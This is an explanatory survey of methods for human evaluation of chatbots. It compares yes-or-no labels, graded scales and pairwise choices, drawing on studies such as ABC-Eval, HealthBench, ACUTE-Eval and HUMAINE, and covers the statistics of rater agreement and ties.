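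The second question is meant to prevent a chatbot from scoring well with vague but safe answers. To demonstrate the problem, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its responses sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. But none of GenericBot's responses were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. The final measure averages the two percentages, giving DialoGPT 51% and GenericBot 35%.

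A response that makes no sense never counts as specific, so the two yes-or-no questions effectively form a three-point scale: 0 for nonsense, 0.5 for sensible but generic, and 1 for sensible and specific. Unlike with an ordinary 1–3 scale, every worker knows what moves a response up a step.

Five workers labelled each response to 1,477 fixed conversation openings. They agreed on 76% of labels for sensibleness and 66% for specificity, with Krippendorff's alpha at 0.42 and 0.30. This agreement is too low to trust one worker's label on one response. Low agreement matters less for a chatbot's overall percentage, because the random error across this many responses is only about one percentage point.

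The average of sensibleness and specificity can still hide differences between chatbots. In free conversation, the older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot had the same overall score, but Mitsuku was more sensible and Cleverbot more specific. Humans scored 86% overall and 97% for sensibleness, which implies about 75% for specificity. People also give generic replies such as "That's nice", so 100% is not a reasonable target. The full version of Meena scored 79% overall.

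Adiwardana and colleagues chose two questions partly because more subjective ones had lowered agreement in their pilots. They did not have workers rate the same responses on a graded scale, so their results can't show which format works better.

### ABC-Eval's four formats

Finch and colleagues tested ABC-Eval against graded scales directly, using 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, 100 for each chatbot and averaging 30 turns. The students rated their own conversations. Third-party raters then judged the transcripts in four ways:

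- yes-or-no labels for 16 behaviours on every chatbot turn
- scores from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions for every chatbot turn
- scores from 1 to 5 on the same eight dimensions for the whole dialogue
- pairwise choices between two dialogues on the same eight dimensions, with ties allowed

Ten of the 16 labels mark faults. A reply can contradict the chatbot's own words, the user's words, common sense or facts. It can also be uninterpretable, antisocial, redundant or irrelevant, ignore the user, or lack empathy. The other six labels are neutral or desirable: showing empathy, using a fact, sharing a preference, sharing something about the chatbot's life, following up on the last turn and changing the topic.

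The four chatbots were hard to tell apart because the team had already dropped two weak ones. In a pilot, those two averaged 1.1 and 1.9 out of 5 for overall quality, while the other four averaged between 3.3 and 4.1.

The researchers measured sensitivity using 32 conversations per chatbot for each of the first three formats, to match the 32 pairs of dialogues per pair of chatbots in the pairwise format. The four chatbots make six pairs, and the table shows how many of these differed significantly at the 5% level.

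| Dimension | Yes-or-no labels, each turn | Graded, each turn | Graded, whole dialogue | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Contradicts itself 5, contradicts user 1, redundant 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | Empathetic 3, lacks empathy 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Informativeness | Uses a fact 5, gets a fact wrong 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance | Ignores user 2, irrelevant 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
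| Average over all 16 labels or 8 dimensions | 3.31 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Median minutes | 15.2 (final set), 25.6 (all 16 labels) | 19.9 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Finch and colleagues conclude that some labels are more sensitive versions of the graded dimensions, and the rows for consistency and emotional understanding support this. But on average, the labels detected almost exactly as many differences as the turn-level graded scores, and at the stricter 1% level the two averages are identical, at 2.75. The gap between judging every turn and judging the whole dialogue is large, so most of ABC-Eval's advantage over an ordinary questionnaire seems to come from judging each turn.

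That gap exists partly because the labels provide more data. A chatbot takes about 15 turns per conversation, so 32 conversations give some 480 labels per behaviour but only 32 dialogue-level scores per dimension. The test for the labels compares proportions of turns and treats turns in the same conversation as independent. They aren't fully independent, because a confused conversation tends to stay confused, so the labels' counts are probably a little too high.

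### Agreement, prediction and distinctness

Two raters judged 100 of the conversations independently. They agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most graded or pairwise judgements. The agreement figures for antisocial and uninterpretable replies were very uncertain because such replies were rare, with fewer than 1% of responses hard to interpret.

The labels also predicted the students' ratings of overall quality better. This held for the groups of labels about emotional understanding, relevance and consistency, while pairwise choices predicted quality worst. Contradictions of common sense were among the strongest predictors, although that label separated only two of the six pairs of chatbots. The two labels about facts separated five and six pairs, but knowledge predicted quality poorly, so a label can distinguish chatbots very well on something that users hardly notice.

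To test whether a format's measures were distinct, the researchers predicted overall quality from all of them together, then removed them one at a time to see which added information the others lacked. Most labels with a strong link to quality did. Turn-level graded scores were similarly distinct, while dialogue-level scores overlapped more. As a set, the labels also explained quality best, but there were 16 of them and only seven dimensions in each of the other formats, excluding overall quality. The measure of fit penalised extra predictors, which makes this comparison fairer.

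Labels also help developers find specific faults to fix, an advantage that none of these tests measures. A developer can learn little from an average consistency score of 3.4. ABC-Eval, however, found that 15–20% of the chatbots' replies contradicted common sense, or two to three replies per conversation, and a developer can look up those replies and work on them.

### What the extra minutes buy

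The 15.2 minutes are for a reduced set of labels that Finch and colleagues chose after seeing the results. A rater using all 16 would need 25.6 minutes, longer than for turn-level graded scores. Because Finch and colleagues picked the labels and assessed them on the same data, the reduced set may also look somewhat better than it would with new chatbots. The 4.4 minutes for pairwise choice appear to be for two dialogues, or about 2.2 minutes each, since the paper's cost estimate only works out if raters spend 4.4 minutes on each pair.

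The sensitivity test used the same number of conversations for each format, but a researcher on a budget would rather know which format detects more in the same time. A student took about 8.1 minutes to hold a conversation. Holding and labelling one with the final set takes 23.3 minutes, compared with 10.9 minutes for holding one and scoring it at the dialogue level. In the time needed for 32 conversations with labels, a researcher could hold and score 68 at the dialogue level. The larger sample would narrow the gap in sensitivity, though nobody has tested by how much.

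The researchers recommend grading whole dialogues as perhaps the cheapest robust measure of overall quality, and adding behaviour labels to identify particular strengths and weaknesses.

### Format and content changed together

ABC-Eval's labels differ from its graded dimensions in what raters judge as well as in the number of possible answers. Raters using the label decide whether the chatbot "contradicts something it said earlier in the dialogue", while raters using the scale score how consistent the turn is from 1 to 5. Because the label names a concrete behaviour, raters might have agreed just as well if they had scored from 1 to 5 how badly the reply contradicted an earlier one. Raters also had to pass training before using the labels, but the paper describes no such training for the graded scales.

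A study could separate these effects by giving equally trained raters four versions of the question:

| | Yes or no | 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad quality | Is this reply consistent? | How consistent is this reply? |
| Concrete behaviour | Does this reply contradict an earlier one? | How badly does this reply contradict an earlier one? |

If the two concrete questions beat the two broad ones by about the same margin whether the answers are yes-or-no or graded, the wording explains the difference. ABC-Eval compared only concrete yes-or-no questions with broad graded ones, and this design would add the other two combinations. My guess is that wording matters more for contradictions, which are mostly present or absent, and that the scale matters more for engagingness, which varies by degree.

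### HealthBench: from labels back to a score

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A grader decides whether the chatbot's response meets each criterion.

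Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how yes-or-no labels become a score. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Negative scores become 0.

In one of their examples, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The criteria are:

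- tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two (+10)
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions giving fluids (+7)
- gives a specific dose of clotting factor (+8)

The response mentions fluids but neither emergency help nor a dose. It earns 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which becomes 0. If it had also opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. This one behaviour decides most of the score because including it earns points and omitting it loses them.

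The points reintroduce a graded judgement, since somebody has to decide that emergency help is worth 10 and fluids 7. But the physicians who write the criteria make that decision once, and every grader then uses the same weights. *ClinConsensus*, by contrast, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a response that meets too few of them. This loses some of the gradation that counting the criteria met had restored.

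Splitting a broad question into narrow ones can improve agreement between raters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such scoring schemes, describes a study of health answers by Mallinar and colleagues. They replaced graded questions with narrow yes-or-no criteria and kept only those most relevant to each user's query. Raters agreed significantly more. As with ABC-Eval, the new questions were more specific as well as yes-or-no, so we can't attribute the improvement to the format alone.

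The survey also reports that on tasks requiring a complete answer, AI judges that gave one overall verdict with detailed instructions outperformed those that checked criteria separately. A judge working through a list can easily miss something important that isn't on it.

### Physicians still disagree

Expert raters can disagree even on narrow criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. Each case paired one response with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgements were "met", that rate implies a kappa of a little under 0.4.

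*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) also splits each expected answer to a university entrance exam question into yes-or-no criteria, and scores responses from 0 to 10 by the share they meet. One criterion for a question about muscle contraction is whether the response names actin and myosin. Two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements, with a kappa of 0.82. The format is the same as HealthBench's, but checking whether an answer names a protein is much easier than checking whether a response hedges appropriately.

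Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' labels and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Their statistical model has no term for the response, so the unexplained part includes variation that arises because some responses meet a criterion and others don't. They therefore go too far in treating all of it as noise in the physicians' judgement.

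The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, so the variance within a case is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for about 60% of the variance, and real differences between responses to the same criterion account for a little over 20%.

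Little of the disagreement comes from strict or lenient physicians. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so the severity adjustments that improved Zara's results would barely help here. Medical specialty also explained almost none of the disagreement.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out relevant context, compared with 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Giving raters fuller scenarios should therefore reduce disagreement, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in it. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the remaining variation comes from settled differences of opinion and how much from inconsistency.

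### A comparison that doesn't work

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the yes-or-no format may have limited what they could observe. As evidence, they compare their intraclass correlation of 2.4% with one of 0.43 for clinicians using graded scales, which they call substantially higher. But the 2.4% is the share of variation due to physicians' leniency, where lower is better, and the 0.43 measures how far clinicians agreed about the answers, where higher is better.

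The 0.43 comes from *MedHELM*, in which Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had clinicians rate 56 model outputs from two medical datasets. They standardised each clinician's scores before calculating agreement, which removed the differences in leniency that the 2.4% measures.

A fairer comparison would use the reliability of a single rater for both formats. From the variances above, one physician's label in HealthBench has a reliability of about 0.28 among responses judged on the same criterion. The MedHELM figure is for scores averaged over multiple clinicians. If each average covers two clinicians, the reliability of one clinician's graded score is about 0.27.

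The two formats produced similar results, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good. The physicians judged different material in the two studies, and the 0.43 is based on only 56 outputs, with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.59. Finding out which format is more reliable for health answers would require the same clinicians to rate the same answers on the same criteria in both formats.

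## Choosing between two conversations or scoring each

To give a graded score or a yes-or-no label, each rater has to keep a standard in mind, such as what deserves a 4. In a pairwise choice, the rater judges each conversation against the other instead. This makes raters easier to compare with one another, but it doesn't measure how good either conversation was.

### What a choice gains

Suppose Ann would give chatbot A's conversation 4.5 and chatbot B's 4.0, while Ben, who is a full point stricter, would give them 3.5 and 3.0. If Ann scores only B and Ben scores only A, the worse chatbot wins by half a point. If each of them chooses between the two conversations, both pick A. A rater's score is the quality of the conversation ($q$) plus the rater's leniency ($b_j$), and the leniency disappears when the same rater compares two conversations:

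$$(q_A + b_j) - (q_B + b_j) = q_A - q_B$$

The effect of severity would also disappear if Ann and Ben each scored both conversations and the researcher subtracted one score from the other. But subtraction fails if a rater gives the first conversation a 5, the top score, and then rates a better one, because the second can't score any higher. A rater who chooses between the two can still pick the better one.

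Choices are also less affected when raters' standards drift. As Chatbot Arena's visitors became harsher in 2024, they rejected more answers, but Chen and colleagues found no trend in how often the stronger model of an unchanged pair won the decided votes (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

Pairwise choices don't cancel out differences in taste between raters, so a researcher who uses them still has to recruit the right mix of people. In HUMAINE, a large study in which participants talk to two anonymous models at once, the model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

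The two conversations may also differ because the people in them said different things. Petrova and colleagues avoided this by sending each message to both models, but then a participant's answer to one model's question also goes to the other model, whose last reply may not have contained a question.

### What a choice loses

Pairwise choices can't show whether chatbots are good enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical Arena model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet visitors voted "both are bad" in 19.4% of comparisons at the start and 20.6% at the end. A leaderboard built only from choices would show the progress but not that visitors still rejected both answers about as often.

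A choice also doesn't record the size of the difference, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. If the differences are normally distributed and small on average, counting wins keeps about 64% of the information in the exact differences, the same share kept when a score is split at the median. This may help explain why pairwise choices separated the fewest chatbots in ABC-Eval. With 32 pairs and no ties, one chatbot has to win at least 23 for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

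Pairwise comparison also spreads the judgements over many pairs. HUMAINE's 28 models form 378 pairs. With five questions per comparison, its 119,890 judgements come from about 24,000 comparisons, or about 63 per pair if spread evenly. Even without ties, a model would need to win about 40 of those 63 for a significant result.

### Turning choices into scores

Researchers don't need that many votes on every pair, because results against other opponents help too. The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a score $z$ and predicts how often chatbot $i$ beats chatbot $j$:

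$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies these and predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A against C, a 69% win rate, even if nobody has compared A with C. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, but researchers can choose to compare only a sample of them, as Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. HUMAINE used an algorithm that picked the pairings with the most uncertain outcomes.

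Like Rasch scores, Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero point. They also rest on the assumption that one number per chatbot is enough to predict its results against any opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this assumption on Chatbot Arena and found that it fails for similar models. This could happen if, for example, two versions of a chatbot differ only slightly in politeness. Raters may pick the more polite version nearly every time, although the same politeness would hardly matter against a completely different chatbot.

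### ACUTE-Eval

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) introduced a method for choosing between whole conversations that many later dialogue studies use. A third-party rater sees two conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person, with the chatbots' lines in colour and the people's in grey. The rater answers one question, such as which speaker sounds more human, and has to pick one of the two. The raters are crowd workers, and each makes only a few choices. The first is a check that compares a person with a weak chatbot, and the researchers discard the work of any rater who prefers the chatbot.

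Before the main study, Li, Weston and Roller tested 13 question wordings covering four dimensions. For each of two tasks, they handpicked one pair of conversations in which a person should clearly beat a weak chatbot, and they collected about 20 answers to each question. For each dimension, they then chose the wording on which workers agreed most.

| Dimension | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
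|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" (87.5%) | "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" (82.5%) |
| Interestingness | If one speaker is interesting and one is boring, which is more interesting? (86.7%) | "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" (69.6%) |
| Humanness | "Which speaker sounds more human?" (76.9%, tied with "more like a real person") | If one is human and one is a bot, which is human? (71.4%) |
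| Knowledge | If one speaker is knowledgeable and one is ignorant, which is more knowledgeable? (100%) | "Which speaker is more well-informed?" (85.0%) |

Testing the wording was a good idea, but the test was too small to choose between most of these questions. With 20 answers, a single worker accounts for the gap between 82.5% and 87.5%. Even the 17-point gap for interestingness has a standard error of about 13 points. The weak chatbots also repeated themselves badly, so the winning questions may be the ones that best draw attention to repetition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee that workers understood a question as intended. The winning question for engagingness asks about preference, and a rater could prefer a speaker for being kind or easy to follow.

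The main study compared seven PersonaChat chatbots and humans in all 28 possible pairings. The choices on engagingness produced a consistent ranking, with no case of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Humans ranked first, but they won only 53% of choices against the best chatbot. The chatbot could have been nearly as engaging as a person, or the human conversations, which were small talk between paid strangers, could have been not very engaging.

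Li and colleagues conclude that their method can be more sensitive than graded scores, but the evidence is mixed. On a second dataset, in which chatbots discuss a topic using Wikipedia, choices about engagingness separated eight of ten pairings and published graded scores separated six. On PersonaChat, nine pairings had published engagingness scores. Graded scores separated five of these and choices only three. When each chatbot talked to itself instead of to a person, which is also cheaper, choices separated all nine. But one model that ranked fifth of eight in conversation with people broke down when talking to itself and came last. The graded scores came from earlier papers with their own workers and sample sizes, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the format.

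A more certain benefit is that researchers can show a new chatbot's conversations side by side with transcripts from an earlier paper, without running the old chatbot again. Graded scores from two papers are hard to compare because the raters and their standards differ.

### Different methods for different chatbots

Smith and colleagues, who found no single best method, compared BlenderBot with each of three other models. BlenderBot is a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and it had to write at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply. The other models were BlenderBot without the minimum length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a model of the same size that had not been trained further on conversations.

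The table shows how often BlenderBot won on the preference question. For graded scores, the researchers drew a score for each model at random and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher.

| BlenderBot against | Choice, each turn | Choice, whole dialogue | Yes-or-no label, each turn | Graded score, whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
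| No conversational training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Dialogue-level choices did best when the models differed in length, probably because longer replies stand out when two conversations are side by side. Turn-level choices did best against the model with no conversational training, because raters were in the middle of a conversation and could easily notice a reply that ignored what they had just said. In that comparison, BlenderBot got 93% on humanness with turn-level choices and only 54% with dialogue-level choices. Dialogue-level graded scores did best when the models differed in size.

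The turn-level percentages are not quite comparable with the others, because they count which model won more turns in each conversation. This moves results away from 50%. BlenderBot's 93%, for example, corresponds to winning 82% of individual turns. The turn-level choices also came from participants and the dialogue-level ones from third parties, so the rater's role may explain some of the difference.

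Smith and colleagues treat an evaluation method as better when it gives BlenderBot a higher win rate, which assumes that BlenderBot is the better model. If crowd workers pick longer replies because they look more substantial, the side-by-side display may exaggerate that bias instead of revealing quality. But graded scores have a problem too, because they depended so much on the day of collection that the researchers had to evaluate all four models at the same time.

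### Users' scores and experts' choices

Choices and scores can also disagree about the same conversations. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa users and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the Alexa Prize in 2018. Each user then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to Gunrock again, and 44% gave a 5. An expert scored 50 of the top-rated conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

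Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of conversations. For each pair, they imagined being the user and chose the conversation that would make them more likely to return. Their choices agreed well (kappa of 0.83), and Liang and colleagues discarded the pairs where the researchers couldn't decide. The table shows how often the researchers preferred the conversation that its user had scored lower.

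| Gap between the users' scores | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45.0% |
| 2 points | 38.3% |
| 3 points | 22.0% |
| 4 points | 15.7% |

A one-point gap predicts which conversation an expert will prefer almost no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Part of the reason is that different users gave the two scores in each pair, and some users rate more harshly than others.

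Liang and colleagues treat the users' scores as noisy and the experts' choices as the standard, which they use to test a program that filters out doubtful scores. But the experts were third-party raters and could only guess how much the users enjoyed the conversations. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the format, the same users would have to hold two conversations, score each one and then choose between them.

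### Conflicts that come from rounding

A perfectly consistent rater can seem to contradict themselves when a study uses both formats. Suppose Ann thinks one reply deserves 4.4 and another 3.6. On a five-point scale she gives both a 4, but she picks the first when she sees them together. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of AI judges, explains that tied scores don't necessarily mean equal quality, because the difference may be too small for the scale to show.

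Given the distribution of scores in the Gunrock data, two conversations picked at random have a 28% chance of getting the same score. If raters always preferred one conversation in direct comparisons, at least 28% of pairs would count as conflicts even if no rater changed their mind.

More points on the scale don't help if the rater uses only a few of them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses separately from 0 to 100, and 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared both responses directly, it rated only 3.9% of the same pairs as ties, although ties were allowed. The direct comparisons also led to better decisions about which response to use, so the added preferences were not just arbitrary. If a study counted every pair that tied in only one format as a contradiction, it would find contradictions in at least 56% of these pairs.

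### Do people contradict their own ratings?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report a similar rate of conflict between human scores and choices. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose the better response in a pair or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

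| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Response 1 scored higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Response 2 scored higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. For about 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Only 14.2% were reversals, in which the response with the higher score lost the direct choice.

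Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they score responses than when they choose between them. In one example, workers who chose between two responses preferred the denser one, while workers who scored each response separately marked it down for its density. However, the scores and choices came from different people, who might have disagreed even if they had used the same format.

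In this study, people using different formats agreed about as well as people using the same one. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among workers making choices, they gave half credit if one side said "equal" and the other named a winner. On that measure, agreement between a fourth worker and the other three was 62.7%. Applying the same half credit to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between scores and choices (40.6 plus half of 45.0). The comparison isn't exact, because one worker's answer is noisier than the combined answer of three, so the format may still have had some effect.

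Bansal and colleagues also asked workers to score two responses side by side, again from 1 to 7. The winners by these scores conflicted with the separate scores on 58% of pairs, although both methods used the same scale. Seeing the responses together may have changed what workers noticed, or any two sets of scores may conflict this often. The study would have needed a second set of separate scores, from different workers, to distinguish these explanations.

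The format could also influence which system a developer prefers. Bansal and colleagues trained one program on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people chose between these responses and those of a reference model, the picks of the program trained on choices won 45.1% of the time, and those of the program trained on scores won 39.2%. When people scored the responses instead, the program trained on scores led by less than one point. With 553 test questions, so small a lead could easily be due to chance, so the advantage of training on choices disappeared but did not clearly reverse.

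### Collecting both from the same people

Scores and choices conflict much less often when the same people give both. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged most pairs of responses. Each annotator first scored both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie but could say that neither response was valid.

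The combined preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. The procedure partly explains this correlation. The annotators had just scored both responses, and most people would avoid contradicting themselves a minute later. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, which raised weighted kappa between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843.

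In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the annotators' combined preference still favoured one response. People could evidently see some differences that the five-point scores did not show, as in the example with Ann.

The second response won slightly more often than the first (41.6% to 36.5%). Annotators may favour what they read last, and researchers usually randomise the order to cancel this out. But the second response also had the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% to 33.9%), so it may have been better on average.

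Collecting both formats for every item is expensive and not always necessary. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) found in its experiments that cheaper ratings quickly give a rough order, while more expensive comparisons are most useful for separating the best items, whose ratings are close together. A team with 20 chatbots could score them all and then run pairwise choices among the top five, which would leave 10 pairs to compare instead of 190.

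### Adding ties to the model

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), earlier work on Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side. Petrova and colleagues instead used an extension that Davidson published in 1970, which gives ties their own probability:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \quad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

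Here $\eta$ is A's advantage over B and $\nu$ is how readily raters declare ties. Each dimension has its own $\nu$. If the chatbots are equal, $\eta$ is 0 and the chance of a tie is $\nu/(2+\nu)$.

HUMAINE's participants declared ties in 10% of comparisons for the overall winner and 65% for trust, ethics and safety. Tie parameters of 0.222 and 3.714 reproduce these rates for equal chatbots. If A has an advantage of 0.3 on both questions, $Z$ is 2.313 for the overall winner and 5.805 for trust, because $e^{0.3}$ is 1.350 and $e^{-0.3}$ is 0.741.

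| | Overall winner ($\nu = 0.222$) | Trust, ethics and safety ($\nu = 3.714$) |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 58% | 23% |
| Tie | 10% | 64% |
| B wins | 32% | 13% |
| Split of decided votes | 65:35 | 65:35 |
| Decided votes per 1,000 comparisons | 904 | 360 |

The decided votes split 65:35 on both questions, because the odds that A wins a decided vote are $e^{2\eta}$, which doesn't depend on $\nu$. But the trust question produces far fewer decided votes. A researcher needs about 90 decided votes for an 80% chance of detecting this advantage at the 5% level, which takes about 100 comparisons for the overall winner and 250 for trust.

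Counting ties as half-wins makes the same advantage look smaller where ties are common. A would get 63% of the points on the overall question and 55% on trust. HUMAINE's published scores count ties this way, so small gaps on trust don't necessarily mean the models are closer on trust than on other dimensions.

### Why most votes on trust were ties

The 65% could mean that the 28 models were about equally trustworthy, or that most conversations gave participants no way to tell. People picked their own topics, and a GPT-4.1 classifier labelled 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking. If someone asks two chatbots for a pasta recipe and gets two good ones, the conversation doesn't show whether either chatbot would be dangerous or dishonest. Petrova and colleagues mention both explanations but lean towards the second, and recommend testing trust in conversations designed for it.

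The tie rate doesn't show which explanation is right, but the votes that weren't ties offer some evidence. If the models were equally trustworthy and raters judged only trust, those votes would split evenly, apart from chance variation. In HUMAINE, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on trust, while Magistral ranked 12th on trust and second on how smoothly it interacted. This suggests that at least some raters saw differences. However, Gemini ranked first on every dimension, so some raters may have voted for it on trust because they liked it in general.

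Research on Chatbot Arena also suggests that a draw can depend more on the question than on the models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets where 30–40% of votes were draws. They found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. For example, a strong model and a mediocre one will tie when asked for the capital of France. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were 4–11% less likely in the tenth of pairings with the largest gaps. Rating systems predicted later votes slightly better when they ignored draws.

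*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Among pairs of Arena models with many votes, ties were clearly more common when the models were closely matched (a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin). But that study averages over many votes per pair, which removes most of the variation between questions and makes a small effect easier to see. Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the question matters more.

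Davidson's formula also predicts that closely matched models tie only slightly more often than unequal ones. If equal models tie 35% of the time, the rate is still 32% when one model wins three-quarters of the decided votes. A single tie is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal.

Researchers could investigate HUMAINE's ties on trust directly by having some participants raise a subject that tests it, such as whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If ties stayed near 65%, it would probably be because the models were similar or because participants couldn't judge medical advice. If ties fell sharply, it would mean the original conversations hadn't tested trust.

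### What forbidding ties would do

A forced choice turns every tie into a vote, but whether this helps depends on how raters pick when they would otherwise have called a tie. In the example above, 640 of 1,000 comparisons on trust were ties. If the raters in those comparisons had slight preferences that split 65:35, like the other votes, a forced choice would keep that split across all 1,000 votes, and the researcher would need about 90 comparisons instead of 250. If they picked at random, the split would narrow to 55:45 and the researcher would need about 710.

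For the overall winner, the corresponding range is only about 90 to 110 comparisons, so forbidding ties matters little there.

Wang and colleagues forbade ties to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. This sometimes seems to work, since 45.5% of the equally scored pairs still had a combined preference. But in 22% of all pairs the annotators disagreed and their preferences averaged out to about zero, which is in effect a tie, so the researchers excluded those pairs from training.

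An AI judge's choices can be unstable when it is forced to pick between two responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two responses differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. When it had to choose, it still picked winners, but often picked a different one when the same question was repeated.

People who are forced to choose may not pick at random. A participant who has discussed pasta with two chatbots and must say which is more trustworthy will probably name the one they liked better. Trust would then appear to correlate with overall quality, even though the conversations revealed nothing about trust. Forced choices can therefore make separate dimensions look like the same one, and they hide the high tie rate that would have let the researcher notice the problem.

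When raters compare two conversations on a single dimension, it is safer to allow ties and ask raters what they mean by them. A single tie button doesn't distinguish between "both were equally good", "both were bad" and "the conversation didn't show this".

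## What a correlation between two dimensions can mean

Scores on different dimensions usually rise and fall together, as they mostly did in PersonaChat. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Responses with high fluency scores tend to have high consistency scores.
2. So fluent responses tend to be consistent.
3. So fluency and consistency are really one quality, and one question would be enough.

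Correlated scores on two dimensions don't prove that the two qualities occur together in the responses, because scores can rise together for reasons unrelated to the responses. A strict rater, for example, gives low scores on both dimensions. Even if the qualities do occur together, they may not be the same. Tall people tend to be heavier, but height and weight are different things. Even at a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the variation in one score is unrelated to the other (1 − 0.9²), so many replies could read well but contradict the previous reply.

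At least five things can produce the correlation, and several can be at work in the same study.

| Cause | Example | Does it remain if different raters score each dimension? |
|---|---|---|
| Better chatbots are better at everything | A larger model writes better and contradicts itself less | Yes |
| Overlapping definitions | A contradiction counts as a "semantic error" under grammaticality | Yes |
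| Shared severity | A strict rater marks both dimensions down | No |
| Halo effect | A rater who enjoyed a joke gives top marks for everything | Only if the raters share the impression |
| Averaging over chatbots | A study correlates seven chatbots' averages, not single ratings | Yes |

### Better chatbots and overlapping definitions

A company that trains a larger model on better data will probably make it both more fluent and more consistent. The correlation between the two is then real, but its size depends on which chatbots are in the study. Suppose four chatbots average 4.2 or 4.6 for fluency and 3.8 or 4.2 for consistency, with one chatbot for each combination. The correlation is 0. Adding a broken chatbot that scores 1.5 on both raises the correlation to 0.97, even though the raters are no worse at telling the two dimensions apart.

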